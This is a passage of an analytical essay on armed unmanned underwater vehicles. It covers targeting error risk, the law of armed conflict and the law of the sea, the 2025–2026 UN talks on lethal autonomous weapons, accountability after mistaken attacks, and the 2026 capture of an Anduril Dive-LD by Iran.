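Objecting to armed UUVs may seem inconsistent if navies already accept homing torpedoes, which attack without supervision once the guidance wire breaks. Ritchey, an American submarine officer who also managed a submarine combat-control programme at Raytheon, wrote in a 2008 prize essay that torpedoes might be considered UUVs, and that in common usage only their short running time and limited flexibility set them apart. He thought these limits came mostly from how navies chose to use torpedoes. Adding a propulsion booster and basic communications to a torpedo could turn it into a simple armed UUV.

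Ritchey was right about the engineering, and the comparison with torpedoes is accurate for some missions. A drone sent to blow up a particular moored submarine does much the same job as a torpedo, only more slowly. Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution called Poseidon a "massive torpedo", according to O'Connor. If a person with good information has to approve each launch, a vehicle like Excalibur is in effect a remotely operated torpedo tube.

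The comparison with torpedoes fails for an underwater drone that patrols until it finds something to attack, because a crew firing a torpedo has normally already detected a particular vessel. Public estimates give the Mk 48 a range of up to about 50 kilometres at 40 knots. It would take about 40 minutes to travel that far, and most attacks would be much shorter. The crew's information is therefore less than an hour old, though they may be wrong about what is there. A torpedo that searched a strip 3 kilometres wide for the last 10 kilometres would cover 30 square kilometres.

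An armed UUV might patrol a square 100 kilometres on each side for 30 days. If its torpedoes have a range of 10 kilometres, they could hit ships that far outside the square, which increases the area at risk from 10,000 to about 14,300 square kilometres. Many of the ships that will pass through that area will not yet have left port when the patrol begins.

| Weapon | Last human decision | Longest time to the explosion | Area where it could attack | What it could hit |
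|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torpedo with its wire intact | The latest command | Minutes | Around the vessel the crew is tracking | Usually the vessel the crew chose |
| Homing torpedo on its own | Firing, or the last command by wire | About 40 minutes | Tens of square kilometres | Any vessel that passes its sonar checks |
| Magnetic mine on the seabed | Laying it | Years | Less than 0.01 square kilometres | Any ship with a strong enough field |
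| CAPTOR | Laying it | Months | A few square kilometres | Any submarine that fits its stored signatures |
| UUV sent to a moored target | Launch, or the last steering command | Hours or days | The berth and its surroundings | Whatever is there on arrival |
| UUV on an armed patrol | The start of the patrol | Weeks | About 14,300 square kilometres | Anything it classifies as an enemy |

The same software is much more dangerous in a UUV than in a torpedo because the UUV searches for longer. Suppose 100 civilian ships a day use a strait, and a weapon mistakes one civilian ship in 1,000 for an enemy warship. A torpedo that searches the strait for 15 minutes will meet about one civilian ship, so the chance that it attacks one by mistake is about 0.1%. A UUV that patrols the strait for 30 days will meet 3,000. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is about 95%.

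Reducing that chance to 5% would require software that makes no more than about one mistake per 58,000 ships. Demonstrating this would take about 175,000 independent tests without an error, by the rule of thumb for records without failures. A century of torpedo firings can't provide those tests, because hardly any torpedo had to distinguish an enemy from the rest of a month's traffic.

Ritchey's other comparison, with mines, fits a patrol better. He thought armed UUVs would have much the same effect, letting a weak navy keep a strong one out of an area. But he pointed out that mines mostly stay in one place, whereas UUVs could operate almost anywhere, including near an enemy's home ports. People might launch them from a merchant ship or even drop them into the sea from a truck. Governments can warn shipping about a minefield, at least in principle. For a patrolling UUV, they would have to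 declare its whole patrol area dangerous, which would give away much of the secrecy that made the vehicle useful.

Ritchey also thought that most such missions would need little artificial intelligence. A UUV could travel to a known port or strait and launch a missile, which would find a target with its own seeker. This makes the attack technically easier but no more discriminating. As with CAPTOR, the released weapon would select the target, possibly with less information about the surrounding traffic than the vehicle had.

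A navy could make a patrolling UUV more like a torpedo by requiring human permission to fire, as the ethical control proposal does, and making each permission expire quickly. If the permission lasted 30 minutes and covered one small area, the vehicle in the strait would meet about two civilian ships while free to fire, and the chance of a mistaken attack would be about 0.2%. Project CUTLASS would be a good place to test such a rule, but its published aims don't include one.

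## Law and policy on weapons that lose contact with their operators

A person can judge whether each attack by an armed UUV is lawful if the UUV needs permission every time, but a UUV that attacks while out of contact relies on judgements people made hours or weeks earlier. Nasu and Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, found no rule of international law written specifically for autonomous weapons at sea, so governments have to apply the general law of armed conflict.

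### Duties before and during an attack

That law puts four main duties on people who plan to use a new weapon. Limits set before launch can help with each of them, but only partly:

| Duty | What people must do | A limit that could help | What the limit can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only military targets | Keep the torpedo below 50 metres, where it can't hit surface ships | Whether a submarine is neutral |
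| Proportionality | Refrain if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage | End the patrol after six hours and allow one attack | Changes in traffic, or in the target's importance, during those hours |
| Precautions | Verify the target, choose the means that endanger civilians least, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Stay in an area that people have just searched | What to do about a ship that arrives later |
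| Weapons review | Determine before fielding the weapon whether the law would forbid its use | Lock the targeting software after the review | How the software will treat vessels it has never encountered |

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out all four duties. The United States and Turkey have not joined it, but Schmitt and Thurnher note that most of its rules on attacks reflect customary law, which also binds countries outside the treaty. The protocol's targeting rules apply to attacks from the sea on targets ashore, but fighting between ships falls mostly under older treaties and custom.

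A torpedo can check the depth limit in the table without an operator, but a weapon meant for surface ships would have to classify every ship it encountered.

Judging proportionality requires forecasting both the harm and the advantage of an attack. Sinking a troop transport may be very valuable the day before a landing and almost worthless a week later. A commander who launches a weapon on a month-long mission can't know which situation it will meet. Sparrow and Lucas add that damage to the environment and the deaths of enemy sailors matter ethically even where the law does not count them, and that weighing such factors would be very difficult for machines.

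The duty to call off an attack is the hardest to apply to weapons that lose contact with their operators. It arises when it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that too many civilians would die, and nobody can notice this if nobody is watching. It makes more sense to treat the loss of contact as a foreseeable danger, which the commander must allow for when choosing the weapon, the area and the time, than to conclude that the duty never arises. Otherwise, a commander could escape the duty by choosing a weapon that can't report back.

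A United Nations expert group spent three years discussing limits of this kind under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), recommended limiting a weapon's autonomous attacks by type of target, duration, area and number. It also recommended that the weapon be unable to change these limits significantly by itself.

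The draft also recommended that people be able to deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" that it be able to destroy or neutralise itself. The "and/or" makes a large difference under water, because nobody could deactivate an armed UUV that was out of reach, but a timer might satisfy the recommendation, much as a clock satisfies the 1907 convention's rule on drifting mines. The timer would not prevent a mistaken attack before it ran out.

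Weapons reviews have a different problem because the weapon may keep changing. The December draft called for a further review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies or selects targets. If a navy loaded new sonar signatures before every patrol, it might have to review the same vehicle several times a year.

It may not even be clear which components are part of the weapon. Sparrow and Lucas expected navies to connect large arrays of underwater sensors to a smaller number of armed UUVs. In September 2026 the expert group adopted a definition that covers weapons and technological components "operating together". The legal scholar Aurel Sari argued in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that in such a network the weapon's components could change from one attack to the next. A seabed hydrophone might need a weapons review merely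 because it could supply a target's position. Sari thought it unclear whether governments had intended this.

### The case for and against lawfulness

In 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught law at the US Naval War College, replied the next year and disagreed with nearly every step of the report's argument.

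Human Rights Watch held that these weapons could not meet legal standards. Schmitt and Thurnher accepted that the law would already forbid some conceivable designs, but thought that only particular uses of others would be unlawful. Their view is persuasive for underwater weapons. A torpedo confined to deep water, in an area where only enemy submarines operate, might distinguish its targets well enough, while the same torpedo near the surface of a busy strait would not. That is a reason to restrict where people use the weapon, but it doesn't justify banning every version.

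Critics of autonomous weapons have been accused of ignoring likely improvements in technology. This is a fair reply to the claim that no machine could ever comply with the law. It doesn't help a government that has to review a weapon now, because the reviewers must judge the weapon's current software. For an armed underwater drone, they would need error rates from tests in mixed traffic, and no navy has published any.

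Commentators also disagree about whether a person still makes the decision. Schmitt and Thurnher pointed out that somebody always sets the weapon's parameters and decides to use it in a particular place. Human Rights Watch worried about losing non-legal safeguards, such as a soldier's reluctance to kill someone who is plainly harmless. That safeguard is already weaker under water, since a submarine crew attacking a sonar contact may never see the people on board. But the crew can still hesitate, listen for longer or raise a periscope, which a planner who set the parameters three weeks earlier cannot do.

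Schmitt and Thurnher warned that a ban on autonomous weapons might rule out some that would harm fewer civilians than existing weapons. Whether an autonomous weapon would do so depends on what it replaces. An armed UUV that returned home after a week could well be safer for civilians than a minefield that stayed active for years, but it is much harder to argue that it would be safer than a crewed submarine.

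Finally, they called a ban premature because no such weapon had gone beyond the design stage. But by then CAPTOR, which fits the American definition they quoted, had been in service for decades. Unless one treats mines as a separate class, CAPTOR's long service undermines their claim that the weapons were hypothetical, although it supports their claim that governments have not regarded all such weapons as unlawful.

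They expected the United States to stop keeping a person in the loop, because remote control takes many people, is slow and depends on links that an enemy can jam. These practical pressures have grown since then.

### A target nobody planned for

Suppose operators send an armed UUV to attack a particular frigate in an enemy port. The vehicle loses contact on the way. When it arrives, the frigate has left, and another of the same class is in its berth.

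Under Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, a weapon's classification depends largely on which targets its operators selected. Schmitt and Thurnher described semi-autonomous weapons, a category in the 2012 version, as those that attack specific targets or categories of target that a person has selected. If the operators selected only the first frigate, a vehicle that attacked the second would be choosing its own target and would be an autonomous weapon system. If they selected all frigates of that class, the same attack might count as semi-autonomous.

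A vehicle that required an operator's approval when it had a link, but selected its own targets when it didn't, would count as autonomous from the start. To remain semi-autonomous, it could not fire on the second frigate unless a person had already selected that ship or, as Schmitt and Thurnher describe it, its class.

Robert in den Bosch, chair of the UN expert group, explained on 4 September 2026 that giving a weapon a category of targets does not exclude it from the group's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system if the weapon then decides which members of the category to attack. He contrasted such a category with a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, that the attack's planners had identified themselves, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A weapon ordered to attack any frigate of one class could therefore be semi-autonomous in Schmitt and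 Thurnher's terms but a lethal autonomous weapon system in the UN group's.

In den Bosch also said that the definition depended on what a system could do, regardless of what its designers intended. A UUV with software that could choose targets might therefore meet the definition even if its orders required it to request permission first.

Britain and Turkey both allow for human control exercised before launch. The British Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have appropriate human involvement, but that this could mean either supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits. Turkey told the expert group that references to human control in the group's report should not be read as requiring constant, direct control at every phase. It also read the report as allowing autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection,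 within limits that a person had already authorised.

Self-protection could be a large exception for an armed UUV. The vehicle might classify a warship's approach as an attack and fire, although nobody had chosen that ship as a target. An unarmed survey vehicle could only move away, surface or shut down.

The two governments differed more about what should follow. Turkey said the group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding treaty. At a preparatory meeting later that month, Britain asked for a new mandate that could win broad support, but did not say whether the result should be binding. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* contains the transcript of that meeting.

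### Warship, torpedo or mine?

The law of the sea gives ships, weapons and mines very different rights, and an armed UUV resembles all three. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that:

- belongs to a country's armed forces;
- carries external marks of its nationality;
- is under the command of a commissioned officer;
- has a crew under military discipline.

A UUV can easily meet the first two conditions. An officer ashore could arguably command it, but it has no crew on board, so a plain reading would exclude it. Nasu and Letts give a good reason not to rely on that reading alone, which is that the definition goes back to a 1907 treaty on converting merchant ships into warships, whose drafters had no reason to think about vessels without crews. They do not take a side. They expect the question to stay open until governments' practice becomes widespread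 and nearly uniform, since a new treaty on naval warfare is unlikely.

A UUV's legal status matters mainly because it determines whether the UUV may attack. In a war between countries, only warships may exercise belligerent rights, such as attacking enemy ships or enforcing a blockade. According to Nasu and Letts, a UUV that was a government ship but not a warship could take part only if a warship had launched it and kept sufficient control over it. Otherwise it could use force only in self-defence.

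"Sufficient control" is hard to apply to a vehicle that nobody can contact. If it requires a working link, an armed UUV would lose its right to attack whenever it was out of contact, but if setting the mission beforehand is enough, the UUV could keep that right for weeks. A vehicle launched from a harbour wall would also have no parent warship.

Calling the vehicle a torpedo avoids this difficulty, because the right to attack belongs to whoever fires it. The label fits Sub Sea Baby, the Ukrainian drone that carried its explosive to a moored submarine, much better than it fits Excalibur, which fires a separate torpedo and can return to port. Calling the vehicle a torpedo also makes it subject to the 1907 rule that a torpedo must become harmless after it misses. Calling it a mine would create duties to warn shipping and clear up afterwards.

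Sovereign immunity matters mostly in peacetime. Other countries may not board or seize a foreign warship on the high seas, and the same protection covers government ships on non-commercial service. In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel took an American underwater glider from the South China Sea. The Pentagon called the glider a sovereign immune vessel and demanded it back, while China called it an unidentified device. China returned it five days later, but the legal question remained unsettled. Immunity would not protect a UUV from capture by an enemy in wartime.

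The third issue is passage through another country's territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles (22 km) from its coast. Ships of all countries may pass through if they do nothing that threatens the coastal country's peace or security, but the convention requires submarines "and other underwater vehicles" to travel on the surface and show their flag. A UUV that qualifies as a ship would therefore have a right of passage, but would have to give up its concealment to use it. In straits used for international navigation, ships may travel in their normal way, and many navies take this to mean that submarines may stay submerged.

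| Legal label | Right to attack | Immunity in peacetime | Passage through a foreign territorial sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warship | Its own | Yes | Yes, on the surface |
| Other government ship | Only under a warship's control, or in self-defence | Yes, on non-commercial service | Yes, on the surface |
| Torpedo | Belongs to the vessel that fires it | None as a ship | None |
| Mine | Belongs to the force that lays it | None as a ship | None |

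A government might be tempted to call an underwater drone a warship in peacetime, to claim rights of passage and immunity, and a torpedo in war, to face simpler requirements. Other governments would then have some reason to reject both claims.

Sparrow and Lucas argue that the choice between "vessel" and "weapon" also has ethical consequences, because people expect a vessel, but not a torpedo, to help sailors in distress. They acknowledge that the distinction is blurred, and ask what an autonomous torpedo is if not a "swimming" mine.

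### A target that surrenders

It is unlawful to attack a ship that has surrendered. A crew can signal surrender by lowering its flag, raising a white one, stopping the engines or sending a radio message. A submarine would normally surface first.

Suppose an armed UUV has hit a frigate with one torpedo and has another left. The frigate stops, and its captain broadcasts a surrender. The UUV is 30 metres down, where it can't receive the broadcast or see a flag. It can hear that the engines have stopped, but that could equally mean that the torpedo destroyed them or that the crew is trying to be quiet, and no sonar processing would reliably show which explanation is right.

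A crewed submarine at the same depth would have equally poor information, but its captain could come up, raise a periscope and listen to the radio before deciding whether to fire again. A UUV could also carry a mast with a camera and an antenna. It would then need software that could recognise a surrender, or a link to a person who could.

An attacker can accept a surrender without having room for prisoners. In August 1941, the crew of the German submarine U-570 surrendered to a British aircraft by waving something white. The aircraft couldn't take the crew on board, so it circled, and other aircraft relieved it until ships arrived. An armed UUV could at least hold its fire and report the surrendered vessel's position.

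Planners could avoid much of the problem by requiring new permission for a second attack on the same vessel. The frigate would then be safe after the first hit, whatever signal its captain gave. The drawback is that some damaged warships would escape.

Protecting a submarine that surrenders before it is hit would require a different rule, such as a depth limit. The Mark 24 torpedo's depth limit was meant to protect ships at the surface, but it would also have spared a submarine that surfaced to surrender, without the torpedo having to recognize the surrender. An enemy who knew the rule could also surface to escape, so commanders might be reluctant to adopt it.

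### Survivors in the water

The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 requires parties to a conflict to take all possible measures without delay after each engagement to search for and collect the shipwrecked. Which measures are possible depends on the vessel. Sparrow and Lucas describe an older custom that requires seafarers to rescue anyone lost at sea if they can do so without serious danger to themselves.

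Crewed submarines have often done very little to rescue survivors of the ships they sink, because they have few spare bunks and surfacing exposes them. After the British submarine Conqueror sank the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano in 1982, killing 323 people, it withdrew, and Argentine and Chilean ships rescued more than 700 survivors. In September 1942, the German submarine U-156 sank the liner Laconia and then tried to help the survivors. It took about 200 on board, towed others in lifeboats and broadcast its position to summon help. An American bomber attacked it although it was displaying a Red Cross flag. The German navy then ordered its submarines to stop rescuing survivors.

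Sparrow and Lucas point out that the duty to rescue might be especially strict for an uncrewed vehicle, because it has no crew to endanger. But the duty may not apply to a vehicle that can't carry anyone. If so, a navy could avoid it by designing vehicles that can't carry people. They urge people to think this through before navies deploy many more of these systems.

A 19-tonne vehicle like Excalibur could not take a frigate's crew on board, but it could release a raft or a buoy that sent a distress signal. An immediate signal would give away the vehicle's position, while a one-hour delay would let it get 5.6 kilometres away at 3 knots. But people in water at 5°C may survive for only one to three hours, so a long delay is hard to justify when the vehicle has no crew to protect.

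The vehicle would also have to avoid attacking rescuers. In September 1914 the German submarine U-9 torpedoed the British cruiser Aboukir, then sank two more cruisers that had stopped to help. More than 1,400 men died. The two cruisers were lawful targets because they were warships, but a hospital ship or a neutral ferry might respond to the next sinking. A UUV left in the area with permission to attack would then meet traffic its planners had not expected. A rule suspending its permission to fire after every attack would protect such rescue ships, as well as any crew that had surrendered.

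### The UN talks at the end of 2026

The expert group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) called on the group to complete its work "with a view to future negotiations". The group adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister, whose country led the talks, said 128 countries had agreed to it, according to AFP in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

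The report contains the definition, a requirement for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risks, and provisions on responsibility. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced late changes, including the deletion of important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found the text weaker than the discussions, but good enough to start negotiating a treaty. Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that countries should choose their own forms of human control.

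The decision fell to the CCW's Review Conference in November. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in support of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Under one proposal, governments would have negotiated a binding protocol by 2028. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) described how the proposal was weakened during the last night. A "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements, and a later version dropped the reference to those elements. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. On the morning of 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold, who favours a treaty, concluded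 that governments wanting binding rules would have to seek them outside the CCW. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the agreement left open whether future measures would be binding.

The outcome does not settle whether unsupervised weapons are lawful. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution still apply, and governments can set stricter rules for their own forces. But governments have not agreed on how long a weapon may operate out of contact or how large an area it may cover.

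The December 2025 draft had no provision specific to the sea, and the definition adopted in September does not mention it. The CCW's existing protocol on mines expressly excludes anti-ship mines at sea. General limits on time, area and targets would still be useful for an armed UUV, but they would not settle whether it counts as a warship, how it should respond to a surrender, or what duties apply toward survivors. Governments have yet to agree what the new instrument will contain, so they could address these questions there.

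## Finding out what happened and who is responsible

The captain of a crewed submarine also acts out of contact, under orders that someone else gave before the patrol. On 1 April 1945, the American submarine Queenfish detected a ship by radar in thick fog in the Taiwan Strait. Its captain, Charles Loughlin, took the ship for a destroyer and sank it. The ship was the Awa Maru, a Japanese vessel that the United States had promised safe passage because it had delivered supplies for prisoners of war. About 2,000 people died. The US Navy had broadcast the ship's route to its submarines, but apparently nobody had shown Loughlin the details.

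Loughlin's crew rescued one survivor, who told them the ship's name. Loughlin reported it, so the Navy quickly found out what had happened. A court martial tried him the same month and convicted him of negligence in obeying orders, but his only punishment was a letter of admonition. The American government acknowledged responsibility to Japan.

An armed UUV could easily make the same mistake, for instance if a planner left a protected ship off its list of ships to avoid. But the UUV couldn't ask a survivor for the ship's name, and nobody could put it on trial.

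### Who takes over from the captain

A captain or another officer can also refuse to attack. By most accounts, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 wanted to ready his nuclear torpedo in October 1962, and Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, talked him out of it. Software can block an attack too, but only in circumstances that someone anticipated.

| Captain's function | What an armed UUV can still do | Who takes over the rest |
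|---|---|---|
| Judging the situation | Compare sensor readings with preset rules | The commander and mission planner, before launch |
| Refusing an order | Block actions that someone has forbidden in advance | Anyone who can object before launch, and an operator if there is a link |
| Reporting | Record data and perhaps send short messages | Whoever recovers and analyses the data |
| Standing trial | Nothing | The commander, planner or operator |

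These people can all do part of the captain's job, but none of them is there when the ferry appears, so a planner who would have refused to sink it has no chance to refuse.

Putting them on trial is also harder. A commander can be guilty of a subordinate's war crime if he knew or should have known about it and did nothing. That doctrine doesn't apply well to software, because software can't commit a crime. A prosecutor would have to show that the commander committed one himself, which usually requires intent or at least recklessness. A country's own military law can also punish negligence, as Loughlin's conviction shows, so a navy could still try a planner who carelessly left a protected ship off the list.

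Victims may find it even harder to hold the manufacturer liable. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine helicopter pilot said he had drowned because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The US Supreme Court held that a military supplier is generally not liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew of. A company that had honestly reported its classifier's error rate could use the same defence.

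### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that with some weapons there would be nobody left to hold responsible. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered, and considered who might answer for it:

1. The programmers may have warned that the machine could choose the wrong target. If it learns from experience, they also can't predict all its choices.
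2. The commander who sent it did not choose the target and could not have predicted the choice either.
3. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer.

Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He concluded that using a weapon that acts without a human in the loop would be unethical, and compared it to sending child soldiers to fight, who also act on their own but can't fully answer for what they do.

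The usual reply is that whoever sends the machine is responsible for what it does, since a person still decided to use it. A commander can be at fault without predicting the specific mistake, just as a drunk driver can be at fault without knowing whom he will hit.

Tärnholm and Liwång's *Military autonomous underwater vehicles* describes two hypothetical missions that can test these positions. Both last three weeks without human contact and take place among islands, fishing grounds and busy shipping lanes, near a demilitarised zone and a neutral country called Eastland. In the first, Southland sends a small unarmed AUV to watch ships using a harbour in Northland, its enemy. In the second, the AUV is armed and may attack designated ships entering or leaving that harbour.

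If the unarmed AUV drifts into Eastland's waters, Southland can apologise, and its navy can investigate whether the planner left too small a margin or a sensor failed. This leaves hardly any responsibility gap, because the causes are familiar and the harm is slight.

Suppose the armed AUV sinks a ferry in the third week. If 50 civilian ships a day pass within its reach, it meets 1,050 in three weeks. If it was known to attack one ship in 1,000 by mistake, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one such attack was 65%. The commander who approved the mission was then reckless, and Sparrow's argument doesn't excuse him. If careful tests had instead put the rate at one in a million, the chance would have been about 0.1%, and it would be hard to blame anyone. But people also die in war when a well-made torpedo fails, and few would call torpedoes unethical for that reason. Sparrow's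 demand that someone be responsible for every death seems too strong.

The most troubling case lies between these two, when nobody has measured the error rate. The programmers and the commander could then both say they had no reason to expect the attack. The reply to Sparrow works here only if approving an untested weapon is itself an offence. Otherwise, a navy could protect its officers by testing less.

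Responsibility can also be spread too thinly among several people. If a drone kills everyone on a ferry, the planner may have used last month's ferry timetable, a contractor may have repeated only half the tests after retraining the classifier, and the commander may have skipped part of the briefing. Each mistake might deserve only a reprimand, even though together they caused the deaths. Tärnholm and Liwång recommend that every decision be traceable to a moral consideration and a technical understanding. That would at least show who had decided what, though each person would still be responsible for only a small mistake.

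Tärnholm and Liwång cite the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof's argument that an operator can have meaningful control through what he knows from a briefing about the target, the weapon and the context. This is more persuasive for a pilot who took off an hour ago than for the operator of an AUV in its third week, when the briefing is up to three weeks old. Tärnholm and Liwång acknowledge that a long delay between launch and attack may make such weapons more controversial and affect the ability to abort.

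But their main worry is that people judge machines too harshly. They write that people blame a machine more than a person for the same mistake, and tend to compare the machine's worst case with the human's expected one. They propose building trust by first using unarmed vehicles in operations. This proposal resembles the precedent argument and has the same weakness, unless the navy also recorded which ships the software would have chosen to attack and checked those choices afterwards.

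### What a vehicle records

An AUV typically records its calculated position, depth, speed, battery charge, sonar data, faults and any messages it receives. The MOOS-IvP software can log each new value with the time and the name of the program that produced it. Investigators would also need the mission file and the exact software version, since a classifier may have changed between missions.

Investigators can then reconstruct much of the vehicle's path. Suppose it surfaces after ten hours and GPS places it 280 metres west of its calculated position. If the error grew steadily, the vehicle was about 140 metres further west after five hours than its log showed. If the log placed it 100 metres inside its western boundary at that time, that is evidence that it was about 40 metres outside. This estimate could be badly wrong if the current changed suddenly.

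Investigators can also run the recorded sonar data through the software again to see whether it produces the same result. This can show that a classifier labeled a ferry as a frigate, but often not why. It cannot show what was there if the sonar recording is the only evidence.

Machine records can be better than human memory. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but recordings from the ship's Aegis system showed that it was climbing. Good records and a human captain do not guarantee that anyone will stand trial, however. The Navy did not court-martial the captain, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

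A UUV's records are only useful if someone gets them back. A bare log of 100 bytes a second, without any sonar data, would reach about 181 megabytes in three weeks. Sending it would take seven days at 2,400 bits per second by satellite, or 210 days at 80 bits per second by acoustic modem. Investigators would therefore have little beyond short reports if the vehicle didn't return:

| What happens to the vehicle | What its owner still has | What its owner may lose |
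|---|---|---|
| It returns | The log and sensor data | Anything the vehicle overwrote to save space |
| It sinks | Messages it sent earlier | Everything else, unless someone finds the wreck |
| An enemy captures it | Messages it sent earlier | The log, which the enemy may read, alter or publish selectively |
| Its own warhead destroys it | Messages it sent earlier | All data from the final approach |

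A drone's data can survive even if the drone sinks. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, and almost two years later searchers used REMUS 6000 AUVs to find the wreck at a depth of about 3,900 metres. The flight recorders were still readable. But aircraft recorders carry beacons to help searchers find them, and a navy may not want to fit one to a secret vehicle.

A navy can program a vehicle to erase its data if someone captures and opens it. Erasing the data keeps secrets from the enemy but also destroys evidence of what the vehicle did.

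A vehicle that blows itself up, as Sub Sea Baby presumably did at Novorossiysk, leaves the least evidence. In Tärnholm and Liwång's second mission, the AUV has to report whether it succeeded. That message would be little help in investigating an attack on a ferry, because a vehicle that had classified the ferry as a designated warship would report success. A vehicle that fires a separate torpedo can return with its own log, but the record of the torpedo's last search and choice of target would usually be lost with the torpedo.

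As a partial solution, the vehicle could release a small buoy with a copy of its log before attacking. The buoy could stay on the bottom for a day before surfacing, to avoid revealing the vehicle. An enemy might still find the buoy first, and its copy of the log would not cover the attack itself unless the vehicle kept sending it data.

### The Dive-LD in September 2026

The loss of a Dive-LD in the Strait of Hormuz shows how little the public may learn even when the vehicle survives. The Dive-LD, an AUV made by Anduril, is 5.8 metres long and weighs about 3 tonnes. It can operate for up to ten days and dive to 6,000 metres, and it costs about $2.5 million, according to Ali and Brock (2026) in *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*.

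On 6 September 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guard (IRGC) said it had attacked an American uncrewed submarine trying to enter the strait. Two days later it released a video and photographs of a Dive-LD it said its navy had "trapped" at the entrance that day. The IRGC did not link the two events, as Binnie noted in *Anduril confirms Iran captured UUV*, so it is unclear whether they involved the same vehicle.

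US Central Command (CENTCOM) gave a different account. In *U.S. Central Command Says American Drone Captured by Iran 'Malfunctioned'* (Kalra, 2026), its spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, said the drone had been surveying waters in support of military operations and had malfunctioned. He called it an older model that had collected no sensitive data and carried no classified sonar or radar. He told DefenseScoop that it had been "essentially dead in the water for more than a day".

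Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, confirmed the capture on 9 September. According to Binnie, he said the vehicle had spent months in the region and operated successfully for thousands of hours. He also said it was mass-produced and built for places where "capture is an expected possibility". His account is a reasonable defence of risking the vehicle, but it doesn't explain why it failed.

The Iranian and American accounts could both be true. The vehicle could have broken down and floated to the surface, where an Iranian boat picked it up and called this a trap. A half-knot current would have carried it 12 nautical miles (22 km) in a day, possibly far outside its assigned area. Iran may also have caused the malfunction, perhaps with a net or with false GPS signals while the vehicle was at the surface. CENTCOM has not said what broke.

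It is also unclear when the Americans learned that the drone had stopped. If they knew that it had stopped and where it was, they had more than a day to recover or destroy it. If they had lost it, they may have inferred the time of the malfunction from its last message or a missed rendezvous. Trevithick (2026), in *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy's Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured*, considered it likely that they had completely lost track of it, because nobody destroyed it before or during its retrieval. It is not known whether they tried to recover it.

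A week later, CENTCOM struck two Iranian boats that were trying to seize a surface drone and said that the drone remained under American control, according to Stavrou (2026), writing for the Greek news site Onalert. One likely reason for the different outcome is that operators can track a surface drone by radio and satellite and see that someone is taking it.

Outsiders could confirm what kind of vehicle Iran had. Sutton (2026), in *Underwater Drone Captured By Iran Matches American Anduril Model*, compared the first photograph with known pictures and found that the flood holes, fastenings, small transparent mast and X-shaped rudders matched. The later pictures showed most of the name "Dive-LD" on the hull. They could not establish much else:

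| Question | Iran | CENTCOM or Anduril | What outsiders could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Iran have an American Dive-LD? | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the photographs and Anduril's confirmation |
| Why did it stop working? | The IRGC trapped it | It malfunctioned | No |
| Was it inside its assigned area? | Not addressed | Not addressed | No |
| Was it an advanced model? | One of the most modern | An older model | The Navy unit received this type in April 2025, but the exact version is unknown |
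| Did it hold valuable data? | Yes | No sensitive data | No |

Reuters could not verify Iran's claims, and Ali and Brock noted that the Pentagon's statement did not address them. The Iranian state outlet PressTV claimed in *Prize catch beneath the waves* (2026) that the capture could expose navigation data and seabed intelligence. This is plausible even if none of the data was formally sensitive, since a survey track shows where the Americans were looking. But analysts told Reuters that the drone's software had built-in defences, according to *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* (Stone and Jeans, 2026).

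If the log survived, it might show whether the vehicle broke down on its own and whether it followed its lost-contact rule. Iran has the vehicle and the United States has the mission file, and neither has much reason to publish what it has. The Dive-LD is therefore a confirmed loss with an unknown cause, and it would be wrong to cite it as a precedent for either a machine that exceeded its limits or one that failed safely.

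Sutton could not tell what payload the drone carried and noted that it could conceivably be armed, though there is no evidence that it was. If it had been, the Americans might not have known whether it was safe to approach.

### The REMUS 600 claim and the 2016 glider

On 27 September the IRGC claimed a second capture, according to Xinhua's *Iran's IRGC says captured 2nd U.S. unmanned submersible in Hormuz Strait* (2026). The IRGC said it had used intelligence and electronic warfare to take a REMUS 600 that was spying in the strait, and had given it to specialists to recover its data.

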